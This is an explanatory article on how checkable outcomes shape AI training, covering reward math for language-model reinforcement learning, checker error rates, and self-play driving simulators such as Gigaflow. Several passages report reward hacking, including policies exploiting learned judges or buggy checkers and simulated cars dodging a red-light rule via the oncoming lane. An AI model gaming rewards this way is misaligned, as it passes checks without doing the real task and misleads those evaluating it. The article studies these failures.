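# Training data in domains with and without automatically checkable outcomes

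## What makes an outcome automatically checkable?

Machine-learning systems learn from data, and the data has to show what counts as doing well. For some activities, a computer program can provide this information. For example, it can determine the winner of a chess game from the final position, or run code and check whether the output is right. For other activities, a person has to provide it, which takes time and money, and another person may disagree. This difference affects how much training data developers can get, how far anyone can trust it, and perhaps how reliable the finished system is.

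Some driving outcomes can be checked automatically and others can't. When a simulated car clips a kerb, the simulator registers the contact at once because it already stores the positions of the wheels and the road edge as numbers. It can do this a million times a day without human supervision. But if two real cars collide at a junction and someone asks a question-answering system which driver had right of way, no variable holds the answer. Somebody must read the statements, look at the road markings, find the rule that applies and decide, and a court may later disagree with the insurer.

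A *checker* is any procedure that scores an attempt without a person judging it; much of the technical literature calls it a *verifier*. *Ground truth* is the fact or outcome that should determine whether an attempt succeeded, even if no one has recorded it. In the simulator, the two are nearly the same, because the program's state is the truth about the simulated kerb, though not about real kerbs. The collision may well have a ground truth, but it has no checker.

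### Learning from examples and learning from reward

A system can learn to answer questions by copying. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a very large body of text. They then train it on a smaller set of prompts paired with good answers that people wrote. Both stages adjust the model to make the recorded text more probable. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), the second stage is limited because good written answers are expensive and slow to collect, a fixed set of them does not adapt to new requirements, and for qualities such as tone or creativity there is often no single correct answer to copy.

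Reinforcement learning needs no written answer, because the system makes an attempt, something assigns the attempt a number called the *reward*, and the training procedure makes high-reward attempts more likely. The procedure adjusts the *policy*, the learned rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. A car's policy might map sensor readings to steering and braking, while a language model's policy maps a prompt to a probability for each possible response. The policy π(y|x) gives the probability of response y to prompt x, and the goal of training is to maximise the average reward r(x, y) over the prompts and the policy's own responses.

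Because the policy generates the responses, a checker reduces the number of answers people have to write. Training a model to copy human answers takes a new answer for every example, but with a checker, one arithmetic problem and its recorded answer can yield ten thousand marked attempts. These attempts show the current policy's mistakes, which old examples may not. Somebody still has to supply the problems, unless the checker is strong enough for that step to be automated too. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes theorem-proving systems that propose conjectures, try to prove them, and train further on those whose proofs pass a proof-checking program.

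Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model with rewards computed by a checker, such as an answer key or a test suite. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the term to Tülu 3, a published training recipe, and credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with popularizing the approach.

### One training step

Take a single mathematics problem. The policy attempts it eight times, and the checker gives 1 to each attempt with the right final answer and 0 to the rest. Say two pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the training procedure subtracts this mean from every reward:

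- each pass gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75;
- each failure gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

These differences, called *advantages*, set the direction and strength of the update. The update makes each passing attempt more likely, with weight 0.75, and each failing attempt less likely, with weight 0.25. An attempt is therefore reinforced only if it does better than the policy's other attempts at the same problem.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue for using only this subtraction. The widely used method they set out to correct, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. Here that is about 0.43, so the advantages become roughly +1.73 and −0.58. Liu, Chen and colleagues object that this division gives extra weight to problems the policy almost always or almost never solves.

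If all eight attempts pass, the mean reward is 1 and every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. If all eight fail, the mean is 0 and every advantage is again 0. In both cases the policy doesn't change, even though the attempts used just as much computation.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the general case. If k of G attempts pass, the GRPO update equals √(k(G − k))/G times a term for how the passing attempts differ from the failing ones. With eight attempts, this factor rises from 0 when none pass to 0.33 for one, 0.43 for two and 0.5 for four, then falls back to 0 when all eight pass. A group therefore produces no update if its attempts all pass or all fail, which happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G when the policy solves the problem with probability p. In groups of eight, this probability is under 1% for a problem the policy solves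 half the time and about 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44%.

According to *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026), the share of unanimous groups, in which the sampled answers are all right or all wrong, tends to grow because the policy masters the easy problems while still failing the hard ones. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) discards these groups and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of mixed ones. *NGRPO* (2025) describes this as wasteful, at least for the all-wrong groups, because their data goes unused.

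Besides a checker, reinforcement learning needs a policy that sometimes succeeds. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that a starting model that cannot produce even one correct solution provides no useful signal for training. Whether a task looks checkable also depends partly on which model attempts it. In the post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, 12 models spanning three years attempted the same research-reproduction task. The earliest models' attempts were so far from correct that a check would have had nothing to grade, and the task would have looked uncheckable.

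### Where the verdict comes from

Checkers differ in what they compare an attempt with, and each kind leaves something unexamined.

| Source of the verdict | What the program does | Example | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator state | Reads the variables of a simulated world | A wheel touching a kerb | Whether the real world behaves the same way |
| Answer key | Compares the final answer with a recorded one | Competition mathematics | Whether the recorded answer is right, and whether the reasoning was sound |
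| Executed test | Runs the attempt and inspects the result | Code with a test suite | Behaviour on inputs that nobody tested |
| Formal proof | Checks each step against the rules of a logic | A theorem written in Lean, a proof language | Whether the formal statement captures the intended problem |
| Measured real outcome | Reads an instrument or a record of events | Conductivity of a film that a robot has made | Why the result occurred, and whatever the instrument misses |
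| Learned judge | Scores the attempt with a trained model | Helpfulness of a chat reply | Whether the model's score follows real quality |

Ding and colleagues, who survey AI systems that carry out scientific research, rank checks in eight levels. They use two criteria: whether passing guarantees that the claim is true, and whether a system could pass without establishing the claim. Formal proof ranks first, executed tests second, and simulators and physical measurements third. Human expert judgement is sixth, and a model's own opinion is last. Even a quick test ranks above a careful expert because the order reflects how hard it is for the system being tested to influence the verdict, and experts can be misled.

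The ranking applies to single claims rather than to whole systems. In one of the survey's cases, an AI agent schedules telescope observations. Follow-up observations confirm or refute its choice of targets, but nothing checks its interpretation of a spectrum. Ding and colleagues complain that the well-checked claim often lends credibility to the unchecked one. The same could happen if someone cited a driving system's record of avoiding kerbs as evidence that it drives considerately.

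A learned judge counts as a checker because no person scores each attempt, but it has only automation in common with the other checkers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning for language models, contrasts it with a fixed rule, which returns the same score every time, almost instantly and almost free. A learned reward is an approximation, and a policy in training can find its flaws and earn reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, which is called *reward hacking*. The book advises making tasks checkable by rule wherever possible, and most of its own tasks were chosen partly because they were checkable. Published experience with RLVR is probably also skewed towards problems that suited the method from the start.

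### Automatic and correct are different properties

A checker can make two kinds of error. A *false acceptance* (also called a false positive) passes a wrong attempt, and a *false rejection* (a false negative) fails a right one. A program that compares text character by character will reject "0.5" if the key has "1/2". A test suite will accept a faulty program if none of its tests triggers the fault. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, one study in Gupta and Joshi's review measured a false-rejection rate of 10.4% for a rule-based checker, with no false acceptances. A language model acting as judge had a false-acceptance rate of 33.6% and a false-rejection rate of 16.2%.

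The arithmetic of the training step shows what such errors do. Write ρ⁺ for the false-acceptance rate and ρ⁻ for the false-rejection rate. A right attempt then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. Subtracting the group mean removes whatever both have in common, so the policy learns from the gap:

(1 − ρ⁻) − ρ⁺ = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

The gap is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and about 0.50 for the judge. If errors are random, learning should in theory slow in proportion as the gap shrinks and stop when it reaches zero. Below zero, training should make the policy worse. This prediction fails when errors follow a pattern that the policy can reproduce. For example, if a certain phrase always wins approval, training reinforces that phrase. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether errors follow such a pattern matters more than the error rate.

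*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents freedom from reward-model error as the key advantage of RLVR, and treats solutions that pass without being correct as the only failure mode. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) examined this failure in mathematics, code and structured calls to software tools, using checkers with realistic bugs. Search and simple reinforcement-style optimisation against these checkers produced behaviour with high reward and low correctness.

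Answers to the right-of-way question can also be checked automatically, though not against ground truth. A firm could store ten thousand past collisions with the insurer's ruling on each, then score a system's answers against those rulings. The rulings would be an *answer key*, a set of recorded answers that stands in for ground truth and may contain errors. A system trained on these scores would learn to predict the insurer's rulings, including the mistaken ones.

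### Wei's five properties and Karpathy's three

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes a general rule. The ease of training AI to solve a task, he writes, is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He calls this *verifier's law* and breaks verifiability into five properties:

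1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalability: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

The fifth property matters for groups in which every attempt gets the same result. If eight simulated cars all crash, a pass-or-fail check returns eight zeros and the policy learns nothing. A check that also records how far each car got can give them different scores, which the policy can learn from. Wei's example of a task with all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. He says it is typical of the problems that Google's AlphaEvolve has optimised by a sophisticated form of guess-and-check.

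"Law" is a strong word for this. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, but he acknowledges that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. This evidence therefore includes few hard-to-check tasks on which the rule could have failed, so testing it requires direct comparisons.

In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, writes that a system can practise where the environment is *resettable* (a new attempt can begin), *efficient* (many attempts are possible) and *rewardable* (some automated process scores each attempt). Only the third condition concerns the check. Cameras at a real junction might record a collision perfectly, but nobody can rerun the approach hundreds of times, as a simulator can. For tasks that do not meet the conditions, Karpathy says that either the ability must carry over from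 other training, which he treats as something to hope for, or the system must imitate people, which he calls a weaker means.

Wei's argument rests on the difference in effort between solving a task and checking a solution. A Sudoku puzzle takes many trials to solve but can be checked at a glance. Questions in BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, can require searching hundreds of sites, while a proposed answer is often quick to confirm. Wei adds that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, yet any layperson can soon see whether it works. This last example overstates how easy the checking is, because a layperson can see that the photographs load but not whether the passwords are safe.

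For other tasks, checking an answer takes about as much work as producing one. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers means doing the addition again, and following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing one's own. Some tasks take longer to check. Verifying every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and testing a diet of only bison and broccoli would take years, even though suggesting it takes one sentence. Here checking is being compared with proposing an answer, because anyone who had established that the diet works would already have run the trial.

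A task can move from one group to another if someone does work in advance. An answer key makes any proposed answer to a competition problem trivial to check, and good test cases let someone check a program without tracing its logic. Sometimes the preparation helps only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones is enough to check many answers, but obscure names still have to be looked up. Someone has to do the preparation in each case, but only once, so it is worthwhile when a policy will attempt the same problem thousands of times.

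### Kinds of "hard to check"

Tasks can be hard to check for different reasons. The post *benchmarking real work* distinguishes tasks with unclear goals from tasks with clear goals where it is hard to find out whether anyone has met them. In the second case, the obstacle may be money, time or a missing record, and the remedies differ. The collision at the junction can provide an example of each.

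Some outcomes can be checked, but only with time and money. A competent investigator could work out what happened in a car crash from the skid marks, but it would take two days and a fee. Fact-checking an essay and reading through a long program are similar. *LLM verification* (2025) offers the rule of thumb that checking is cheap where human judgement is itself the ground truth and expensive where the ground truth lies out in the world. Bigger budgets and better tools make such outcomes easier to check.

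Others are *slow*. A court may rule on the collision in eighteen months, a forecast resolves on its date, and the diet shows its effects after years. Ding and colleagues discuss AI agents that predict the results of clinical trials before the trials have run. No computation can supply the true result because it does not exist yet, and the prediction is meant to inform the decision to run the trial. The agents instead offer reasoning that a reviewer can inspect. The reviewer can confirm that the cited evidence exists and that the inference is not obviously fallacious, but cannot confirm the conclusion. Once trials and forecasts have resolved, their results can be used to check answers in training, but only for old questions.

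An outcome is *unobservable* when no later event will reveal it. If no camera or witness caught the traffic light, nobody can find out whether it was amber as the first car crossed the line, even though there is a definite answer. Nor can any instrument measure what would have happened had the driver braked a second earlier. A milder case occurs in automated laboratories, where, as Ding and colleagues note, a system can misidentify a new material because its instruments cannot detect the feature that distinguishes it. Adding an instrument that detects this feature would make the outcome expensive to check rather than unobservable.

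Finally, a verdict can be *disputed* even when everyone has the same facts. Two lawyers may watch the same footage and disagree about whether a driver who edged forward had "given way". *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) uses the term "fuzzy tasks" for tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The systematic flaws are the more troublesome for training. Averaging the verdicts of more judges reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share, and a policy trained on those verdicts will learn the shared errors.

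## How does a driving policy learn from simulated outcomes alone?

A driving simulator avoids most of these difficulties because it generates the events being judged. It stores the position, speed, heading and size of every car, the positions of the road edges, and the colour of each traffic light, so a program can look up whether the light was amber when a car crossed the line.

Developers can use these numbers as labels for perception, the task of working out from sensor data what is around the car. A simulator has to place every pedestrian before it draws a street, so it can supply the pedestrians' exact positions along with the picture. Real footage does not include these positions. According to *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), the usual approach requires a fleet of cars with calibrated cameras, hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings, and three-dimensional labels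 for the objects in them.

The program can also use the same numbers to compute rewards for driving. After each step, it can check whether the car's outline overlaps the road edge or another car's outline, and reduce the reward if it does.

### Gigaflow

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) describes a driving policy that a team at Apple trained without any human driving data, using a simulator they built called Gigaflow.

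Gigaflow represents the road as a set of four-sided shapes about a metre long and each road user as a rectangle, with no images. The simulator has eight maps with a total of 136 km of lanes, and it stretches, skews and mirrors them into 128 variants. It places up to 150 vehicles at random on a map and gives each one a destination, often with a few waypoints. Merges and traffic jams happen without being scripted because many vehicles are heading for their destinations at once.

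Each vehicle receives its own speed and steering angle, the nearby lanes, road edges and traffic lights, and the positions and speeds of up to 20 other road users, but not their destinations. Every 0.3 simulated seconds, the policy picks one of 12 actions, each a combination of a change in forward acceleration and a change in sideways acceleration.

A simulator also needs a way to control the other cars. Cars that follow simple rules behave too predictably, and recorded cars keep to their original paths whatever the learner does. Gigaflow uses *self-play*, in which copies of the same policy act as one another's partners or opponents. One neural network controls every vehicle and learns from what happens to all of them. The traffic is chaotic at first and becomes more competent as the policy improves, so the training situations get harder without anyone designing them.

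A policy trained only among copies of itself may learn to rely on their habits. Gigaflow makes the copies differ by randomising their rewards. At the start of each episode, every vehicle draws its own weights for collisions, comfort, red lights and so on. The collision weight can be anything from 0 to 3, so some vehicles drive very carefully and others do little to avoid crashing. The policy sees the weights of the vehicle it is driving but has to cope with the other vehicles without seeing theirs. The simulator also makes up to 5% of vehicles occasionally blind to other traffic and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

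Some independent evidence suggests that this variety matters. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained policies by self-play for up to 100 billion steps and tested them both among their own copies and among rule-based cars. More training did not close the gap between the two tests, and the paper describes Gigaflow's randomised rewards as a compelling solution. The variety has limits, though. *SHRED* (2026), which trains vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians together, points out that all of Gigaflow's road users, including pedestrians, share one model of motion designed for vehicles.

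The training step resembles the one for mathematics problems, but the baseline comes from a second network, called the *critic*, rather than from the average of eight attempts at the same problem. The critic estimates how much reward to expect from each situation, and the advantage is roughly how much better or worse things went than that estimate. Most driving is uneventful and goes as expected, so its advantages are close to zero and contribute little to training, just as when all eight attempts at a mathematics problem get the same verdict. Gigaflow discards these moments, about 80% of the total, which more than doubles the speed of training.

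Gigaflow generates and learns from 42 years of driving experience per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. A full run takes just under ten days and covers 1.6 billion km. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the cost at under $5 per million km, which works out at less than $8,000 for the whole run. The policy needs much of this driving. In a test where several lanes narrow to one, vehicles left their lanes and crashed after 100 million steps of training. After a billion steps, they avoided collisions but mostly failed to merge. All of them got through reliably only after 100 billion steps.

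### What the results measure

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three outside benchmarks without training on any of them. It scored 94.7 on CARLA against a previous best of 88.3, 93.8 on nuPlan against 92.2, and 99.2 on Waymax against at most 94.3. Waymax has no overall score, so the team combined progress, collisions and off-road driving into one.

In the nuPlan and Waymax tests, a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other cars, so the abstract's description of the policy driving "amidst human drivers" is only partly accurate. The formula sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car in front. Both simulators take their scenes from recordings of real traffic, so the cars started where human drivers had been, and in Waymax they also followed the human drivers' paths, but the formula determined how they reacted.

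In simulation, the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or over 3 million km, between collisions or departures from the road. The paper compares this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States. However, the simulated test was easier than training. The team removed the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion, cut the traffic to 50 vehicles per map, restored conventional traffic lights and let the policy make decisions more than four times as often. Every vehicle also had weights that favoured safety. The figure therefore describes how rarely careful copies of one policy crash into each other, so comparing it with people on real roads doesn't tell us much.

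Getting to such low rates also took a lot of human work on the checker, although no person scored individual attempts. Once real mistakes were rare, errors in the simulator made up a large share of the recorded failures. For example, some map files had gaps less than a millimetre wide between neighbouring lanes, and a car whose corner fell into one was counted as off the road. The team fixed this false rejection by treating any point within 15 cm of the road as on it. They found such bugs by watching videos of collisions and road departures, then fixed the code and trained again, repeating this many times.

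### A reward function in numbers

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained similar policies on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy one. Their reward function is similar to Gigaflow's but simpler. It adds up the terms below. C is a weight that the simulator draws separately for each vehicle and term, and one step lasts a tenth of a second. The last column converts the reward into waypoints, using the highest possible weight.

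| Outcome | Reward | Range of C | Worth in waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +0.25 | none | +1 |
| Hitting a vehicle at v metres per second | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 | −10 at 15 m/s |
| Hitting the road border at v metres per second | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 | −10 at 15 m/s |
| Crossing the stop line at a red light | −C | 0 to 1 | −4 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering harder than 3 m/s² | −C per step | 0 to 0.01 | −0.4 per second |
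| Being d metres from the preferred position in the lane | C(−d + 0.05/e^(d − 0.5)) per step | 0.000025 to 0.0025 | −0.1 per second at 1 m |
| Pointing at an angle α (in radians) to the lane | C(min(cos α, 0) + 0.0025(1 − 2α/π)) per step | 0.000025 to 0.025 | −1 per second facing backwards |
| Moving at 2.5 m/s or more | +0.00025 × max(cos α, 0) per step | none | +0.01 per second |

A car with a collision weight of 1 that crashes at 15 m/s (54 km/h) receives a penalty of 1 × (1 + 0.1 × 15) = 2.5. Each waypoint is worth 0.25 and a car has at most eight in an episode, so the penalty exceeds the 2 it could earn by reaching them all. Braking hard for three seconds to avoid the crash adds a penalty of at most 0.3. When the collision weight is 0.5 or more, a crash also ends the car's attempt, and it loses any reward it would have earned afterwards.

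For a car with a collision weight of 0.1, the penalty for the same crash is only 0.25, equal to the reward for one waypoint, and the attempt continues. These cars drive differently. Late in training, 49% of collisions involved at least one vehicle with a weight below 0.1, although only about 19% of random pairs of vehicles would include one.

The weights determine how much collision risk is worth taking to make progress, and the amount can be surprisingly high. Suppose a car with a collision weight of 1 can reach a waypoint only by squeezing through a gap. Leaving aside later rewards, trying has a positive expected reward if 0.25(1 − p) is greater than 2.5p, where p is the probability of a crash at 15 m/s. This holds for any p below about 9%, which includes risks no sensible driver would take. In practice there is usually less reason to take the risk, because waiting only delays the waypoint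 and a crash also forfeits later rewards.

The table also shows how much people contribute to training without human driving data. For example, people supply the rule that cars should face the same way as the lane, by storing the lane's direction in the map and penalising driving against it in the reward. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward function minimalistic. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, count nine individually tuned terms in it and describe this kind of reward design as labour-intensive and brittle. Both descriptions seem fair, because each term is simple but somebody had to think of it and choose its weight.

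### What is easy to score and what isn't

A collision is easy to score because it depends only on where two outlines are at a given moment, and the same is true of leaving the road. Running a red light is nearly as easy to score, but the exact rule matters. The Tartu rule penalised crossing a painted line, and the trained cars sometimes drove around the line in the oncoming lane.

Courtesy is harder to check automatically. Sisask and colleagues write that they have yet to find a general algorithm for determining whether a vehicle yielded at a stop line. If two cars approach a junction and one slows down, it may be giving way or just slowing for the bend. To tell the difference, a program would have to determine what each car would have done without the other. A simulator could in principle rerun the scene with one car removed, which is impossible on a real road, but someone would still have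 to decide how much slowing counts as yielding. Some courtesies are easier to turn into rules. For example, Sisask and colleagues suggest a penalty for driving past a pedestrian who is waiting to cross.

Predictability is a different problem because it depends on what other people expect, and the simulator has no variable for that. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies that maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. Self-play can hide this problem. If every copy of the policy has learned that the car on the left goes first, they will all get through a junction without colliding, and the collision check will detect no fault, even in a country where the car on the right has priority.

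Self-play is simpler in chess because one player's gain is the other's loss, so a reward for winning is enough to produce strong play against anyone. Cornelisse and colleagues explain that drivers have separate goals but also have to coordinate, and that many sets of conventions may work. A policy rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. The researchers call such conventions "alien", meaning that they work among copies of the policy but are incompatible with how people drive.

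### Adding thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues added a small amount of human data rather than more reward terms. Their reward function gives +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise.

They first trained a policy to copy human drivers, using as little as 30 minutes of recorded driving. This policy, called the *anchor*, is not good enough to drive well by itself. They then froze it and trained a new policy from scratch by self-play, with a penalty for straying from the anchor:

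training loss = self-play loss + λ × KL(anchor ‖ policy)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the anchor's in the same situation. λ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty applies in the situations the new policy gets into, including ones that never came up in the 30 minutes of recordings. The new policy trains on 20 billion simulated steps, about 63 years of experience, while the penalty keeps it closer to human habits.

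The team tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users followed recorded human paths. The policy trained by self-play alone caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes, and adding 30 minutes of human data lowered the rate to 0.7%. The rate was 0.6% with three hours of data and 0.8% with 30 hours, so more data brought little further benefit. A strong imitation model caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes after training on 52 days of human driving, and in 12.5% with only 30 minutes.

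The other measures are more mixed. Adding 30 minutes of human data raised the share of scenes in which the car left the road from 0.6% to 1.4%. The share of scenes completed without a collision or road departure barely changed, from 96.7% to 96.8%. The main change was in how the policy failed and how it drove. Under pure self-play, 23.3% of at-fault collisions involved a change in speed above 15 mph, where the risk of serious injury rises substantially. With an anchor, this fell to 2.0%. In the team's videos, the anchored policies also kept longer gaps, avoided cutting in and yielded at junctions. They took an average of 64 steps to finish a scene, compared with 38 for pure self-play. This makes sense because reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, which encourages a policy to hurry, while people mostly want to arrive on time.

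The 30-minute figure counts only the driving that the anchor copies. The simulated scenes also use human data, taking their maps, starting positions and destinations from a much larger collection of recordings. These recordings are easier to obtain than good demonstrations, but they still take work to collect. Researchers also disagree about whether a policy should imitate human driving at all. *TerraZero* (2026), which describes a simulator for self-play without demonstrations, objects that penalties for departing from human driving tie a policy to the recorded behaviour and stop it exploring beyond it. How serious this is depends on the situation, since departing from human driving is useful if the policy finds a better way to recover from a skid but dangerous if it finds a new convention for roundabouts.

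### From simulator state to camera images

All of these policies receive exact positions and speeds, whereas a real car has to infer them from its sensors. Training directly on simulated camera images is possible but slow, because every step requires rendering a realistic image and running it through a large vision network. Several teams in 2026 instead trained a *teacher* that receives the simulator's state, then used it to train a *student* that takes images as input.

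Xiong and colleagues at Applied Intuition, a vehicle software company, describe this as separating learning to drive from learning to see. Their teacher learned by self-play over 2.4 billion simulated km. They trained the student on about 51 hours of real driving, or 1.83 million camera frames, each paired with a description of the scene as positions and outlines. The teacher takes the description as input and gives a probability for each possible action. The student learns to give the same probabilities from the image, and its training doesn't use the human driver's actions.

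The student scored 0.490 on HUGSim, a test with realistic images in which the car's actions affect what happens next. The teacher, which had access to the exact state, scored 0.520, and the best earlier camera-based system in the comparison scored 0.452. But in the most extreme scenes, where other cars may deliberately hit the policy's car, the student scored 0.150 and the earlier system scored 0.255.

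This method doesn't need expert driving, but it still needs labels. The frames are real, so the scene descriptions had to come from a labelled dataset rather than from the simulator. The teacher learned among plain boxes, which have no brake lights or hand signals, so the student has not learned to respond to those. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) instead trains an image-based student in the simulator, with help from a self-play teacher, then adapts the student's perception to real images.

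*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, also trains a teacher on exact state and a student on camera images. The teacher learns in scenes that start from real recordings, mostly among rule-based cars. Its reward includes penalties for serious events and a bonus for reaching the goal, but it multiplies six softer measures of safety, compliance and comfort, so the policy can't make up for a low score on one with high scores on the others, as it could if they were added. If five are perfect and the sixth is 0.2, the product is 0.2, whereas the average would be 0.87.

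The student can also learn from several versions of the same scene. A recording shows only what one driver did, but the teacher can show how it would drive from the same starting point to a different destination. With extra simulated data, the student scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real camera recordings, while the human driver in those recordings scored 94.8. This doesn't establish that the student drives better than a person, because it chooses between several proposed paths using a component trained to predict a rule-based driving score like NAVSIM's, and the human driver wasn't trying to maximise that score.

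The report says the system uses no human trajectories as supervision. During training, however, the teacher's goals are points that the human driver went on to reach, so the recordings help determine where the teacher should go, though not how it gets there. In the configuration Xiaomi uses for deployment on real roads, copies of the policy drive some of the surrounding simulated cars, because rule-based and recorded traffic doesn't respond to the car as real drivers would.

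## How well do simulated driving scores predict behaviour on real roads?

A driving policy can lose most of its score when it moves to another simulator. Sisask and colleagues trained their Tartu policies in the PufferDrive simulator, then tested them in two others, Waymax and CARLA. They tried two neural-network designs with the same hardware and similar training times. The table gives the scores out of 100, with Gigaflow's for comparison.

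| Policy | Waymax | CARLA, LAV routes | CARLA, Longest6 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tartu, Deep Sets network | 93.6 | 27 | 18 |
| Tartu, Transformer network | 96.4 | 17 | 23 |
| Gigaflow | 99.2 | 99 | 92 |

The Tartu policies score slightly worse than Gigaflow in Waymax but very poorly in CARLA, and which of the two policies does better in CARLA depends on the routes. One reason for the difference between the simulators is that CARLA deducts points for running red lights and stop signs, which the Waymax score ignores. The Transformer policy was about as good as Gigaflow at avoiding collisions with vehicles and pedestrians in CARLA.

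The researchers inspected 110 of the Transformer policy's red-light violations. In about 84% of them, the light changed to red after the car had already crossed the stop line. The training rule penalised only crossing the line on a red light, whereas CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light changes. In the other 16%, the policy hacked the reward by driving around the line through the oncoming lane.

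Neither simulator settles whether the larger group matters on a real road, because that depends on local traffic law. Driving through a red light in the oncoming lane would be dangerous anywhere. The mismatch in definitions may not be the whole explanation. As far as Sisask and colleagues know, Gigaflow modelled traffic lights in much the same way, yet it hardly ever ran a red light in CARLA. Gigaflow had trained on CARLA's maps, so moving to CARLA was a smaller change for it than for the Tartu policies.

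The stop-sign violations have a simpler cause. The Tartu map stores stop lines and yield lines as one type of object. Yield signs are much more common in the city, so the team treated every line as a yield line and gave no penalty for driving over it. They watched recordings of 117 violations in CARLA:

- in 62%, there was no other vehicle at the junction, or none that the car had to interact with;
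- in 24%, the car stopped to yield, but before or after the sign;
- in 14%, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation.

The policy had learned to avoid other cars rather than to obey signs. In a further test, the team set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes, although a human driver in its place would expect the other car to wait. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed who gave way in only one scene.

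### Where the simulation gap comes from

The *simulation gap* is the set of differences between a simulator and the real world that change how a policy behaves. Some of these differences come from sensors. The Tartu policies receive the exact positions of objects, even those behind a wall that a real car couldn't see. Real detections also contain errors, so Sisask and colleagues conclude that training must include noise and objects hidden from the policies before they can work on the road.

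A crash in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 shows why hidden objects matter in simulation. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), a child got out of a car in a queue and ran into the road between it and the car ahead. A driverless taxi travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. A simulator that gave the driving software the child's position while she was still between the cars would make this scene much easier than it was on the real road.

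Unrealistic physics is another source of mismatch between simulation and real roads. PufferDrive originally put no limit on tyre grip, and early Tartu policies took sharp bends at impossible speeds. A car rounding a bend of radius r at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r, and its tyres can supply at most μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.81 m/s². On a bend with a 20-metre radius, the limit is about 42 km/h if μ is 0.7 and 57 km/h if μ is 1.3. The Tartu team drew a value of μ in this range for each car and hid it from the policy, so the policy had to learn to drive in a way that worked across the range. The range doesn't cover icy roads, which Estonia has in winter.

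The researchers also multiplied each car's steering and acceleration commands by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Without this variation, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little.

Other road users may not behave as they did in training. In CARLA, the Tartu policy sometimes pulled out to pass a car while another was coming the other way. The policy's car and the oncoming one braked in time, but neither then made room for the other, so both stayed there. Sisask and colleagues say one fault of their policies is relying too much on other vehicles to cooperate. Simulated traffic can also make a policy look worse than it is. In 20% of the 56 Waymax failures they examined, another vehicle had appeared in front of the policy's car or inside it.

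The last source of mismatch between simulated scores and real driving is rules that nobody encoded. The Tartu reward has no term for giving way to pedestrians. The policy stopped in 39% of the 64 scenes where a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14% of scenes, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut in front in 15%. More training among simulated cars might not change this, because the reward doesn't distinguish between stopping for a pedestrian and passing close by.

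Developers can use experience on real roads to correct some of these differences. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, uses a learned judge to flag poor driving in records of more than 100 million autonomous miles. It then trains its driving policy on the flagged cases in a simulator. This can only help with problems that the judge detects.

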